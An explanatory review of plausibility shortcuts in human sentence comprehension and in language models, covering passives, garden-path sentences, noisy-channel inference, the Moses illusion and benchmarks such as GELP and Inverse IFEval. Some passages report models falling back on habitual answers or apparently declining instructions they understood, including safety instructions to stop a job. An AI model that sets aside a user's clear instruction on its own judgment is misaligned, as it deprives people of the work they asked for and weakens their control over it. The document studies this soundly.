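# Plausibility shortcuts and unusual instructions in language models

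## What a plausibility shortcut is and how a test can reveal one

In the sentence "The dog was bitten by the man", the man does the biting. *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) describes an experiment in which college students heard this sentence and had to name the one who acted. Many got it wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make a similar error. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) reports that when a user asks for an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, some models choose the correct one.

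Both errors may come from a plausibility shortcut, which means answering based on what is usually true or usually asked when the words mean something else. The alternative is compositional comprehension, which means working out a sentence's meaning from its words and how they fit together. For the biting sentence, this requires identifying the thematic roles, or who did what to whom. The agent acts and the patient undergoes the action, and the words "was" and "by" make the man the agent although he comes last. With instructions, the usual expectation is that someone who asks a question wants the right answer. This is nearly always true, and a model can acquire a training habit, a response that training has made its default for that kind of request.

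Shortcuts are often useful because speakers make slips. A listener who hears "I left the briefcase in my cigar" does well to assume that the cigar was left in the briefcase. But as Ferreira and Patson point out, people sometimes need to express a strange idea, and then the same kind of correction makes the listener misunderstand. Some safety instructions, such as an order to stop a job halfway or to leave a fault alone until someone has looked at it, are strange in this sense because they differ from what such jobs normally require.

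### How training could favour the usual response

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In the first stage, the model is trained to predict each next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

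A text predictor does well by giving high probability to whatever usually comes next, and this tendency can persist in tasks where probability should not matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 messages to decode from a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so a likely message should be no easier than an unlikely one, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the unlikely ones. It also did better on familiar calculations. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it made mistakes when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31. These scores are for a 2023 model, but the tendency behind them comes from text prediction itself. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) gives more direct evidence of it by comparing the probabilities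 that models assign to possible and impossible events. The models were worse at preferring the possible event when the impossible one used more typical or more closely related words.

Developers next train the base model on examples of instructions and good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that run against training conventions, reports that people write these responses to an idealised pattern that is correct, readable and in a standard format. Its researchers had helped prepare such examples. Hardly any example rewards a deliberate mistake. The paper calls the result "cognitive inertia". Many developers also train on human ratings of a model's answers. Research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) traces the narrower range of tuned models' writing partly to raters' liking for familiar text. That finding concerns style,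 so it is only weak evidence about how models handle instructions.

Some models then receive reasoning training, in which they learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers reward the model when a program verifies its answer, typically in mathematics or code. This training could strengthen the habit of solving the standard version of a problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that were able to follow a user's unusual condition but fell back on a familiar solution, in one case turning a simple problem into a more complicated standard one. The training could also weaken the habit, because the intermediate steps give the model more chance to account for an unusual condition, and developers can reward the model for following precise instructions too.

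It is hard to say how much each stage contributes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training, most of it on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 9 days of later training. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that text prediction shapes a model more because it lasts so much longer. But training time seems a poor measure of influence, because the later stages train directly on the kind of exchange that users have with the model. *Inverse IFEval* tested models on English requests for deliberately incorrect answers, and scores ranged from 0 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 93.91 out of 100 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models learned by text prediction, so such a wide spread suggests that later training matters a good deal.

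### Items on which wording and expectation disagree

A reader of "The man was bitten by the dog" can identify the dog as the agent either by working through the grammar or by ignoring it and picking the likelier biter. A model with no grasp of the passive could therefore get a perfect score on a test made up of such sentences. Most ordinary text is like this, so a shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time. Only items on which the two methods give different answers can show which one the model used.

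Researchers usually make such items by changing one detail of an ordinary one. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, swapped the nouns in sentences such as "The boy kicked the ball" to get "The ball kicked the boy". Vocabulary, length and grammar stay the same. Two items form a matched pair if they differ only in the detail that should change the answer. For instructions, Farajidizaji and Raina changed only the line above the question, from a request for the correct option to a request for an incorrect one.

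On surprising items with two possible answers, a model that always took the shortcut would score 0%, one that guessed would score about 50%, and one that always followed the words would score 100%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested an older version of ChatGPT with negation and with a rule that swapped true and false, and on one measure the model scored 70 to 80%, so it was making some use of the rule. But the score alone doesn't show how often the model took the shortcut. A model could score 70% by following the rule on 70% of items and taking the shortcut on the other 30%, or by following the rule on 40% and guessing on the rest, without ever taking the shortcut.

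Having more answers to choose from helps distinguish a shortcut from guessing, because a shortcut predicts one particular mistake. In a question with four options, a guess is correct a quarter of the time. Farajidizaji and Raina asked the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 billion parameters, for wrong answers to questions on reading passages written for middle-school pupils. Where it had answered correctly under the normal instruction, it gave the correct answer again 95.72% of the time, far more often than guessing would produce. The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, did so 4.15% of the time.

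### Three controls

A model can fail on a surprising item for reasons other than its expectations. Before calling the failure a plausibility shortcut, a researcher has to show that the model can do the ordinary task, that it registered the unusual wording, and that it doesn't fail in the same way on an item that is equally odd but doesn't contradict any expectation.

Ability is the easiest of these to check, and skipping the check can mislead in either direction. A model that cannot understand a passage will fail on surprising questions about it for reasons that have nothing to do with surprise. If the instruction is to choose a wrong option, on the other hand, the same model will look obedient, since random choice among four options gives a wrong one 75% of the time. Farajidizaji and Raina deal with both problems by counting failures only on questions that the model gets right under the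 normal instruction. Their failure rate is a conditional probability:

failure rate = P(correct answer when told to avoid it | correct answer when asked for it)

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, apply a similar filter to sentences like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". They discard any sentence type on which a model scores below 80% when tested without a second task.

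It is harder to establish whether a model has registered an instruction. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models familiar tasks under altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. A model that gives the base-10 sum may be unable to add in base 9, or it may not have registered the words "base 9". To distinguish these cases, Wu and colleagues added a counterfactual comprehension check, a much easier question under the same rule, such as which number comes next. In base 9 the number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has not registered the rule. The check's weakness is that for most tasks it is in a separate prompt, so a model can pass it and still lose track of the rule partway through a longer sum.

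The third control is for oddity. Unusual items tend to be harder in several ways at once. They may use rarer constructions or need an extra step. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked models to give the right answer to multiple-choice questions in an odd form, such as spelled backwards or in alternating capitals. These requests don't contradict any belief about the world, and the answer is still the true one. GPT-4o scored 0.81 when it only had to give the letter of the right option, and 0.32 less when it had to manipulate the option's text in such ways. Without such a comparison, a researcher who saw a drop of that size on a request for wrong answers might easily attribute all of it to training habit.

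In a human example from Ferreira and Patson, the students who misread "The dog was bitten by the man" had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", although that construction is much less common than the passive, so rarity cannot explain their errors. Implausibility alone cannot explain them either, because both sentences describe the same unlikely event. Ferreira and Patson propose that English speakers tend to take the first noun as the agent, which gives the right reading of "It was the man who bit the dog" and the wrong reading of the passive.

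An example with invented figures shows how controlling for oddity can change a conclusion. Suppose a model gets 96% of ordinary items right but only 70% of surprising ones. The 26-point gap looks like the effect of a shortcut. But suppose the model also scores 72% on items that are just as odd but don't defy any expectation. Oddity then accounts for 24 of the 26 points (96 − 72), and expectation for only 2 (72 − 70). With 1,000 separate items in each set, the standard error of that 2-point difference is also about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the model had instead scored 94% on the odd but unsurprising items, expectation would account for 24 of the 26 points.

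The accuracy of the subtraction depends on how closely the two kinds of odd item match. Researchers can equalise length, number of steps and word frequency, but they have no general measure of oddity. Instructions are especially hard to match because almost any unusual request, even spelling an answer backwards, departs from some training habit. If the comparison items also trigger a habit, the subtraction will underestimate the effect of expectation.

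Real data can resemble the invented figures. Asami and Sugawara collected yes-or-no answers from 304 people and took the majority of three responses to each item. People were right on 85.4% of the items with implausible sentences and 87.9% of the plausible versions, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points. Without the plausible versions, the first figure might have been taken as evidence that implausibility misleads people about one time in seven. Accuracy varied much more with the correct answer, from 96.7% where it was "yes" to 76.5% where it was "no". Asami and Sugawara interpret this as a tendency to say "yes" whenever the question shared its words with the sentence.

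### What a failed instruction can mean

If a model passes the tests of ability and oddity but still gives the right answer to a user who asked for a wrong one, at least three explanations remain. The model's behavior can look the same under all of them.

The model may have misread the instruction, in effect processing "select an incorrect option" as the much more common "select the correct option". A comprehension check of the kind Wu and colleagues devised should catch this, and clearer wording should help. Wording does matter for some models. When Farajidizaji and Raina worded their request three ways for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on school science questions, the failure rate averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. This doesn't settle whether the model misread the instruction, because more emphatic wording could also help by pushing harder against a habit.

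Alternatively, the model may have read the instruction correctly but followed its habit anyway. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* interprets its cases this way: the models could follow the condition but still prioritized the conventional solution. For someone relying on such a model to obey a safety instruction, this is a worse problem than bad phrasing, because the model could pass every comprehension check and still do what it usually does.

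The remaining possibility is that the model understood the instruction and declined to follow it. It might have assumed the user misspoke, much as a listener does with the briefcase and the cigar, or its training might discourage false statements even on request. The closest evidence comes from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), which tested models on sentences with one clause nested inside another. Some of the reasoning models' written steps showed them "refusing implausible answers". These steps are useful evidence, but they may omit some of what shaped the answer. If the model did decline, improving its comprehension will not fix the failure, and the developer has to decide when a model should set aside an instruction it has understood.

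Many tests collect answers in a way that cannot distinguish between these accounts. For their multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina switched off written reasoning and compared only the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D. The model could not object or ask whether the user meant the instruction, so any reluctance would have been recorded as a choice of letter. They acknowledge that their measures show when a model fails to follow an instruction but not why it fails.

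## Experiments on people who misread implausible sentences

Fernanda Ferreira published the experiments on "The dog was bitten by the man" in 2003. After each test sentence, her participants named either the "do-er" (the agent) or the "acted-on" (the patient). *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* (Christianson, Luke and Ferreira, 2010) describes her materials. Active sentences such as "The dog bit the man" and sentences such as "It was the dog that bit the man" put the agent first. Passives and sentences such as "It was the man that the dog bit" put the patient first. The events could be likely (a dog biting a man), unlikely (a man biting a dog), impossible (cheese eating a mouse) or equally likely in either direction (a woman visiting a man).

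In *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, Cutter, Paterson and Filik give approximate accuracy across Ferreira's three experiments. In the usual word order, with the agent first, participants got about 96% right whether or not the event was plausible. In the unusual order, with the patient first, implausibility lowered accuracy from about 86% to about 72%.

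Plausibility shortcuts can explain only some of these errors. People also got about 14% of plausible patient-first sentences wrong, for example by naming the man as the biter after hearing "The man was bitten by the dog", which replaces a likely event with an unlikely one. Ferreira proposed that listeners use two rules of thumb, that the first noun is the agent and that the likelier meaning is the right one. Both rules give the wrong answer for "The dog was bitten by the man". They conflict for "The man bit the dog", where the first-noun rule gives the right answer. She needed both rules to model the results, with word order weighted more heavily. Since most answers were correct even where both rules gave the wrong one, she assumed that listeners also carry out a full grammatical analysis, which usually determines their answer.

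Christianson, Luke and Ferreira repeated the experiment with the 24 sentences that had misled people most, and analysed data from 72 participants. After hearing "The angler was caught by the fish", a participant might see "Catcher = fish?" and press a button for yes or no. On questions about the agent, accuracy was 99.5% for plausible actives, 91% for implausible actives, 90% for plausible passives and 74% for implausible passives. The order matches Ferreira's, but implausibility also lowered accuracy on actives, and the drop was not statistically significantly larger for passives. On questions about the patient ("Catchee = angler?"), accuracy was between 75% and 83% in every condition, and neither the passive nor implausibility had a significant effect. The replication supports the claim that passives and implausible events each cause errors, but gives weaker support to the claim that implausibility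 causes errors only in combination with an unusual word order.

The experiment also had a measure that didn't depend on whether participants answered correctly. After each question, they described a line drawing. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard, which psychologists call structural priming, so a passive sentence should lead to more passive descriptions. That happened after plausible sentences. After implausible ones the effect reversed, and people produced more passives after an active such as "The fish caught the angler", as if some of them had turned it into "The fish was caught by the angler" to make sense of it. The reversal remained when Christianson and colleagues counted only trials with correct answers, so a listener could apparently answer correctly and still retain a trace of the sensible version. The effect was small, though, with passives making up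 no more than about 5% of the descriptions in any condition.

### Misreadings that last and errors that go unnoticed

A garden-path sentence leads readers into an interpretation that its later words rule out. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", readers at first take the baby to be the one Anna dressed. But "spit up" needs a subject, and "the baby" is the only one available, so Anna must have dressed herself. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues write in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (2001) that researchers had generally assumed readers either repaired their first interpretation completely or failed to make sense of the sentence. Questions about what people had understood showed that readers can also repair it only partly. After "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", Ferreira and Patson report, most people say yes when asked whether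 Mary bathed the baby. They seem to accept that the baby played in the crib while still believing that Mary bathed it.

Word order causes the initial mistake, since a noun right after a verb is usually its object. Plausibility affects whether readers correct it. People made significantly fewer errors on "While Anna dressed the baby splashed in the tub", where the ending makes it unlikely that Anna was dressing the baby.

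The "Moses illusion", which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981, involves no difficult grammar. When asked "How many of each type of animal did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The illusion depends on how similar the wrong name is to the right one. Moses and Noah are both major Old Testament figures, and an unrelated name would be much easier to catch. Ferreira and Patson suggest that people understand the question well enough to recognise the story but not deeply enough to notice the difference between the two men. People also tend to miss the problem in "Where should the authorities bury the survivors?" In both cases they answer the question that someone would normally ask. Of the human errors described here, this one most resembles a model giving the right answer when a user has asked for a wrong one.

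### Shallow analysis or correction of errors

Good-enough processing is the theory that people often build a partial or inaccurate meaning that is sufficient for the task at hand. Ferreira and Patson argue that conversation rarely requires more, since a listener usually only has to reply suitably or nod, and the next sentence arrives before there is time to consider every detail. Someone who hears "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars" may never work out who has the binoculars, because their reply doesn't depend on it. On this theory, misreadings are a side effect of saving effort. Quick rules of thumb produce an interpretation before the listener has finished analyzing the grammar, and the listener sometimes accepts it.

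According to the theory of noisy-channel inference, readers weigh how likely a meaning is against how likely it is that the sentence contains an error. Someone who reads "The mother gave the candle the daughter" may conclude that the writer left out "to". The misreading is then a reasonable guess about what the writer meant, and making it may take extra work. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, set out the formula that Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi proposed in 2013, which in words is:

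P(intended | heard) ∝ P(intended) × P(heard | intended)

The left side is the probability that the speaker intended a particular sentence, given what the listener heard. P(intended) is the probability that someone would want to say that sentence, which is higher for sensible events and common constructions. P(heard | intended) is the probability that a slip by the speaker or a mistake in perception would turn the intended sentence into the one heard. The listener computes this product for each candidate sentence and adopts the one with the highest product.

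Invented numbers can illustrate how the two factors trade off. Suppose people are 1,000 times as likely to want to say that a candle went to a daughter as that a daughter went to a candle. Suppose that someone who means the sensible sentence drops the "to" once in 100 times, and that someone who means the strange one always says it correctly. The odds in favour of the sensible meaning are then 1,000 × 1/100, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. If the slip happens only once in 10,000 times, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, and the probability falls to about 9%. A rational listener should then take the sentence literally, even though the event is just as strange as before.

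The odds can also flip when the listener comes to expect strange sentences from a speaker. After hearing several, the listener might lower the prior odds in favor of the sensible meaning from 1,000:1 to 50:1. Even with a slip rate of 1 in 100, the literal meaning is then twice as likely as the sensible one.

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested these predictions with written sentences and yes-or-no questions. After "The ball kicked the girl", for example, they asked whether the ball kicked something or someone, and "yes" was the literal answer. They grouped sentences by the errors a reader would have to assume in order to reach a sensible meaning. In some versions of the experiment they also changed the other sentences that participants read. Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, reports how often people gave the literal answer:

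| Error the reader must assume, and setting | Literal answers |
|---|---|
| Two changes ("The ball kicked the girl") | 93.4% |
| One extra word ("The mother gave the daughter to the candle") | 66.1% |
| One missing word ("The mother gave the candle the daughter") | 46.0% |
| One change of either kind | 56.1% |
| One change, among many faulty sentences | 42.7% |
| One change, among more implausible sentences | 72.6% |

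People often assumed one error but seldom two. They were also more willing to assume that a word was missing than that one had been added. This makes sense, because adding a word by mistake requires the speaker to happen on that particular word, while omitting one does not.

To make errors seem more common, the researchers added a word, removed a word or swapped nearby words in 30 of the 60 filler sentences. Literal answers to the one-change sentences fell by about 13 points. To make strange events seem more common, they raised the share of implausible sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen, and literal answers rose by about 16 points. The formula predicts the direction of both shifts. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* describes a replication with a new design. Missing words again led to more non-literal readings than extra words did, and people who had seen faulty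 sentences gave more non-literal readings.

Gibson's group also had the same person record the sentences with and without a foreign accent. Listeners interpreted the candle sentences non-literally about 20 percentage points more often when they heard the accent, presumably because they expected more mistakes from a non-native speaker. The accent made no significant difference for active and passive sentences, which need two corrections.

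Bader and Meng used German to test which errors readers are willing to assume. German marks the subject and object with different articles, *der* and *den*, so "Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" means that the lettuce watered the gardener. In their first experiment, 48 German speakers answered 99.2% of questions correctly after plausible subject-first sentences. Accuracy was about 26 points lower after implausible object-first sentences, but implausible subject-first sentences caused few errors. This difference fits the formula, because swapping the two articles makes both kinds of implausible sentence sensible, but gives the object-first sentence a much more common word order and the subject-first sentence a rarer one.

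Implausible German passives also caused few errors. If readers relied on a rule that the first noun is the agent, they should have misread the passives too, since the patient also comes first in those. This supports noisy-channel inference, but less than it might seem, because the object-first sentence differs from an ordinary one only in its two articles, which a hasty reader could miss more easily than the words that mark a passive. Bader and Meng tested whether readers were correcting letters, but concluded that they were exchanging whole words.

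### Whether the question causes the error

In Ferreira's experiments, people got more than a quarter of the implausible patient-first sentences wrong. When Gibson used yes-or-no questions, people hardly misread passives. Across three of his experiments, errors were only 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points more common on implausible passives than on implausible actives. In 2018, Bader and Meng asked people to judge quickly whether a sentence was plausible. Anyone who misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as describing a dog biting a man should have called it plausible, but participants were highly accurate on plausible and implausible sentences in both word orders.

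Bader and Meng concluded that people understand the sentence correctly and make the mistake when they answer. To name the "do-er", participants have to search a fragile memory of the sentence, using cues such as where the do-er usually appears and what kind of creature usually bites. In this sentence, both cues point to the dog. Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, also separates comprehension from judgment, and describes only the judgment as "good enough".

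Cutter, Paterson and Filik tested the idea without asking readers about the sentence. They had 60 younger and 60 older adults read texts a few words at a time, pressing a key to see the next part. One text began "It was the king that was executed by the peasant." Its second sentence said that either the peasant or the king rode home afterwards. Someone who had understood the first sentence should slow down when the executed king rides home, while someone who had reversed the roles should slow down when the peasant does. The researchers compared the first sentence with "It was the peasant that executed the king", which puts the agent first.

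In the last part of the second sentence, readers took 110 milliseconds longer over the king's ride than the peasant's when the first sentence had the agent first, and 128 milliseconds longer when it had the patient first. If 28% of readers had reversed the roles in the patient-first version, and had slowed by the same amount over the peasant's ride instead, the difference in that version would have been roughly 48 milliseconds (110 × (0.72 − 0.28)) rather than 128. The statistical analysis favoured the absence of any such reduction by about 22 to 1.

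One reply is that people read as deeply as a task requires, so they may have read more carefully because another sentence was coming. Cutter and colleagues consider this unlikely because Ferreira's participants knew they would have to name agents and patients, and did so on a third of trials, which should have made them more careful about roles than ordinary readers. This argument seems right for passives but doesn't settle the question for other misreadings. Under the noisy-channel account, people should rarely correct a sentence that needs two changes anyway. Cutter and colleagues suggest repeating the test with sentences like the one about the candle, which people misread much more often.

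For garden-path sentences, Ferreira and Patson point to an experiment in which participants simply recalled the sentence, either immediately or after a delay. Most still recalled that Mary bathed the baby, so the wording of a question cannot have suggested this. But recall also depends on memory. In a later eye-tracking study, Slattery and colleagues found that readers went on to treat the sentence as if they had worked out its grammar correctly. They argued that the first interpretation stays in memory alongside the corrected one. The priming results are also inconclusive, because participants answered the question before they described the drawing, and Christianson and colleagues acknowledge that the question may prompt people to reconcile the two interpretations.

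The evidence that reading matters is better for the candle sentences. Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2024), in *Eye-movements during reading and noisy-channel inference making*, tracked the eyes of 48 younger and 52 older adults. People gave the literal answer 59% of the time after sentences like "The mother handed the candle the daughter", compared with 81% for the implausible version with an extra "to" and about 90% for plausible sentences. Older adults gave fewer literal answers than younger ones to both kinds of implausible sentence. People's answers were related to where they had looked. The researchers had expected readers to be more literal if they had looked directly at the "to", or at the gap where it was missing, because they would have better evidence of what was on the page.

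An association between gaze and answers would be surprising if the question were the only source of error. It doesn't prove that looking at the right place prevents a misreading, since readers may look there because they have noticed something odd. Misperception cannot explain most of the errors. In a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, people misinterpreted implausible sentences at the usual rate, yet reproduced them with 99% accuracy just after answering questions about them.

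### Both processes in the same reader

Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, proposes that good-enough processing and error correction compete within the same person. The two theories make similar predictions about what readers take a sentence to mean but different ones about whether they notice a problem. A reader who skims "The mother gave the candle the daughter" may think it is fine, while one who restores the missing "to" should be more likely to know something was wrong.

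Paape therefore asked people to judge both whether they understood the sentence and whether it was formally correct. He analysed nearly 23,000 responses from 355 people to six kinds of faulty sentence and their controls. "Get it, incorrect", the answer he associates with conscious correction, was more common than "get it, correct" for five of the six. The exception was sentences like "No test is too difficult to fail", which people called both understandable and correct more than 75% of the time. Seeing what is wrong with that sentence takes careful thought, so most readers may not notice anything to correct.

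He then fitted a model to the answers and response times together. In the model, good-enough processing, correction and rejection run in parallel, and whichever finishes first determines the response. The fit indicated that the three trade off against one another during reading. People's responses also differed, partly depending on how much grammatical errors bothered them and how charitably they interpreted others.

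The proposal explains why neither theory has replaced the other. But the experiment favoured conscious correction, because its instructions gave examples of slips and told participants to judge whether each sentence was correct. The link between answers and processes is also an assumption, since someone who corrected a sentence without noticing would answer "get it, correct", just as a skimmer would. Paape compared his model with one that allowed for unconscious correction, and his own predicted the data better. Even so, people sometimes called grammatical sentences incorrect, so the answers are an imperfect record of what readers did.

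Recordings of brain activity have not resolved the dispute. The brain produces a positive electrical response, called the P600, about 600 milliseconds after some problematic words. Gibson and his colleagues found a P600 when a sentence about a storyteller ended with "an amusing antidote", where "anecdote" would have made sense, but not when it ended with "hearse". They interpret the response as a sign that the reader is correcting an error. Other researchers found the same response to a sentence in which a fox shot a poacher. Ferreira and Patson cite that result as evidence for good-enough processing, arguing that a quick, sensible interpretation conflicted with the grammar.

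A wrong answer is even harder to interpret than a brain response. Someone who says that the daughter received the candle may have ignored the grammar, restored a missing "to", or understood the sentence and then retrieved the wrong noun. Researchers have learned a lot about when people give that answer by varying the word order, the size of the error, the surrounding sentences and the question. To find out which process produced it, they need a second measure, such as the correctness judgment Paape used or the time a person spends on the next sentence. They also need a justified assumption about how that measure relates to the process.

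## The same sentence tests given to language models

A language model can answer the same comprehension questions as a person, so researchers can check whether it makes the same mistakes. Asami and Sugawara designed their noun-swapped sentences for this purpose. Their dataset, GELP (short for "good-enough language processing"), has 7,680 items in eight grammatical constructions, including actives, passives and two ways of describing a gift ("gave the girl the apple" and "gave the apple to the girl"). They had GPT-3.5 write the plausible versions and corrected them by hand. To vary the load on memory, they used each sentence alone or joined it to one or two unrelated clauses, as in "The girl bought the cup and the ball kicked the boy".

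The human readers in GELP showed almost no plausibility effect, so there is little of it for a model to reproduce. They mostly erred by answering "yes" when the correct answer was "no", and they did this more often when sentences had extra clauses. With two extra clauses, they answered 67.3% of the "no" questions correctly, down from 86.9% with none, while accuracy on "yes" questions never fell below 94.5%.

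The models were 24 small versions of BERT, which Google released in 2018. They differed in their number of layers and attention heads (components that move information between words). The full-sized version came closest to people, giving the majority human answer on 74.3% of items. Its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 86.6% for people. It was almost always right when the correct answer was "yes". When the correct answer was "no", it scored 83.3% on simple actives, 43.5% on passives and only 7.0% on constructions with three nouns, such as descriptions of gifts, where people scored 66.0%. It seems to answer "yes" whenever two sentences share their words, whether or not the event is likely. After Asami and Sugawara retrained it with 800 similar examples, its agreement with people rose to 84.3%, so at least some of its errors came from a gap in its training.

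### Reading a sentence while adding numbers

People under mental strain tend to rely more on plausibility, and Emura and Sugawara tested whether models do too. They took GELP sentences with two extra clauses and put sums between the words. A text might begin "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633", which contains both "The cocktail blended the bartender" and "5 + 6 = x5633". In one condition, the model read the sentence without sums. In another, it read the mixed text and ignored the sums. In the last, it had to solve the sums as well as answer a yes-or-no question about the sentence. The sums ranged from two one-digit numbers to three 30-digit numbers.

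Their measure, called difference-in-differences, compares two gaps:

plausibility gap = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

effect of the second task = gap when solving the sums − gap when not solving them

The subtraction removes any loss of accuracy common to both kinds of sentence. Emura and Sugawara calculated the effect twice for each item, once against the plain sentence and once against the mixed text with sums to ignore. The second comparison is more informative because the model reads the same mix of words and numbers in both conditions.

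They also ran a small version of the experiment on people, using only sums of two one-digit numbers. They worked out the gaps before rounding:

| Task | Plausible | Implausible | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 95% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Sums to ignore | 88% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Sums to solve | 82% | 75% | 6.4 |

The gap was 3.9 points wider when people solved the sums than when they saw the sentence alone, and 2.9 points wider than when they ignored the sums. These figures come from the 14 of 33 recruits who passed the screening, a group Emura and Sugawara considered too small for a statistical test.

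Three of the seven models showed a similar pattern. In four of the six constructions left after filtering, GPT-4o did worse on implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini also did worse in four constructions, although their accuracy stayed near 100%. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) did worse on the mixed text whether or not they had to solve the sums.

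The kinds of mistakes the models made fit a plausibility shortcut. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini had the most trouble with sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o also had trouble with passives. Without their small grammatical words, these sentences become sensible sequences such as "chef send friend gift". A model that keeps track of the main words but loses track of "to", "was" or "by" will tend to choose the likely event.

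Emura and Sugawara conclude that models, like people, fall back on plausibility when they have fewer resources left for the sentence. But the models could also have done worse on the double task because they followed its prompt, which told them to put the quality of their arithmetic ahead of the question about the sentence. The prompt for ignoring the sums did not. Emura and Sugawara also dropped every trial with a wrong sum. This shows that the model did the arithmetic in the remaining trials, but it may have lowered performance further by favouring trials in which the model neglected the sentence.

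Scores near 100% also make it hard to interpret changes in the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences. Suppose a model gets 99% of plausible sentences and 98% of implausible ones right, or odds of 99 to 1 and 49 to 1. If a second task cuts both odds to a fifth, accuracy falls to about 95% and 91%. The gap grows from 1 point to more than 4, even though both odds fell by the same proportion. Small changes in the gap for o3-mini and o4-mini could arise this way, without any change in how the models process the sentences.

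The three models also made more of these mistakes when the right answer was "no", which resembles the tendency to agree that Asami and Sugawara saw in people. If a model reads "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and says "yes" when asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail, it may prefer the sensible event or just tend to agree. Questions whose right answer is "yes" can separate these explanations. When the model is asked whether the cocktail blended the bartender, a tendency to agree makes the correct "yes" more likely, while a preference for the sensible event makes "no" more likely. On such questions, all seven models had a larger plausibility gap when they had to solve the sums, because they got more of the implausible sentences wrong. This is the study's best evidence of a plausibility shortcut, and it includes the four models whose overall results showed no clear effect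 of the second task.

### Questions that assume something false

Models can also overlook a false detail, as people do in the question about Moses and the ark. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 50 new questions of this kind, such as one about the architect of the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid" (it is in Barcelona). If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without correcting the location, they reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if it then answered correctly. A late version of GPT-3 fell for the illusion in 72% of the questions and pointed out the error in 18%. In a 2023 revision, they reported that GPT-4 pointed out 88% of the errors, compared with 26% for people.

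GPT-3 caught many more of the errors, 54%, when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions. It already had the facts it needed to catch them, but without that warning it usually answered the question someone would normally ask.

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, got much lower scores from ChatGPT in January 2023. It reported an error in 13% of questions with a close substitute, such as calling the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, and in 17% of those with a more distant one, such as a mouse. People also miss close substitutes more often. But Hagendorff and colleagues found that the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT caught 74% of the errors in their questions. Cai and colleagues told the model to either answer or say "wrong", whereas Hagendorff and colleagues accepted free replies, so a model could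 name Gaudí and also correct the city. The questions differed too, so the form of reply may explain only part of the difference in scores.

A related test concerns presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. "Did the audience applaud after the speech?" presupposes that there was a speech. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 German questions that placed politicians at a rival party's conference, and asked three models each question three times. One question was whether the audience had applauded when a left-wing politician stopped her magic show at the conference of the right-wing AfD. GPT-4o rejected the false presuppositions in 84.08% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 15.55% and Mistral-7B in 2.44%. Mistral-7B accepted them in 91.51% of its replies.

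A preference for likely events cannot explain these results, because a magic show at a rival's conference is very unlikely. The relevant expectation is that a question's assumptions are true. People who ask whether an audience applauded nearly always know that something happened on stage, and a model that relies on this pattern will accept whatever the question takes for granted. Small models may also have had too little information about German politicians to detect the false assumptions. Sieker and colleagues chose assumptions so blatantly false that they expected people to reject them, but they did not test the questions on people.

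In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic illusion" much more broadly, for any confident wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under some other wording or setting, with no added information. If no variation produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Their method extends the knowledge check that Hagendorff and colleagues used. Kim, Gal and colleagues tried up to 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten were enough for fairly stable labels.

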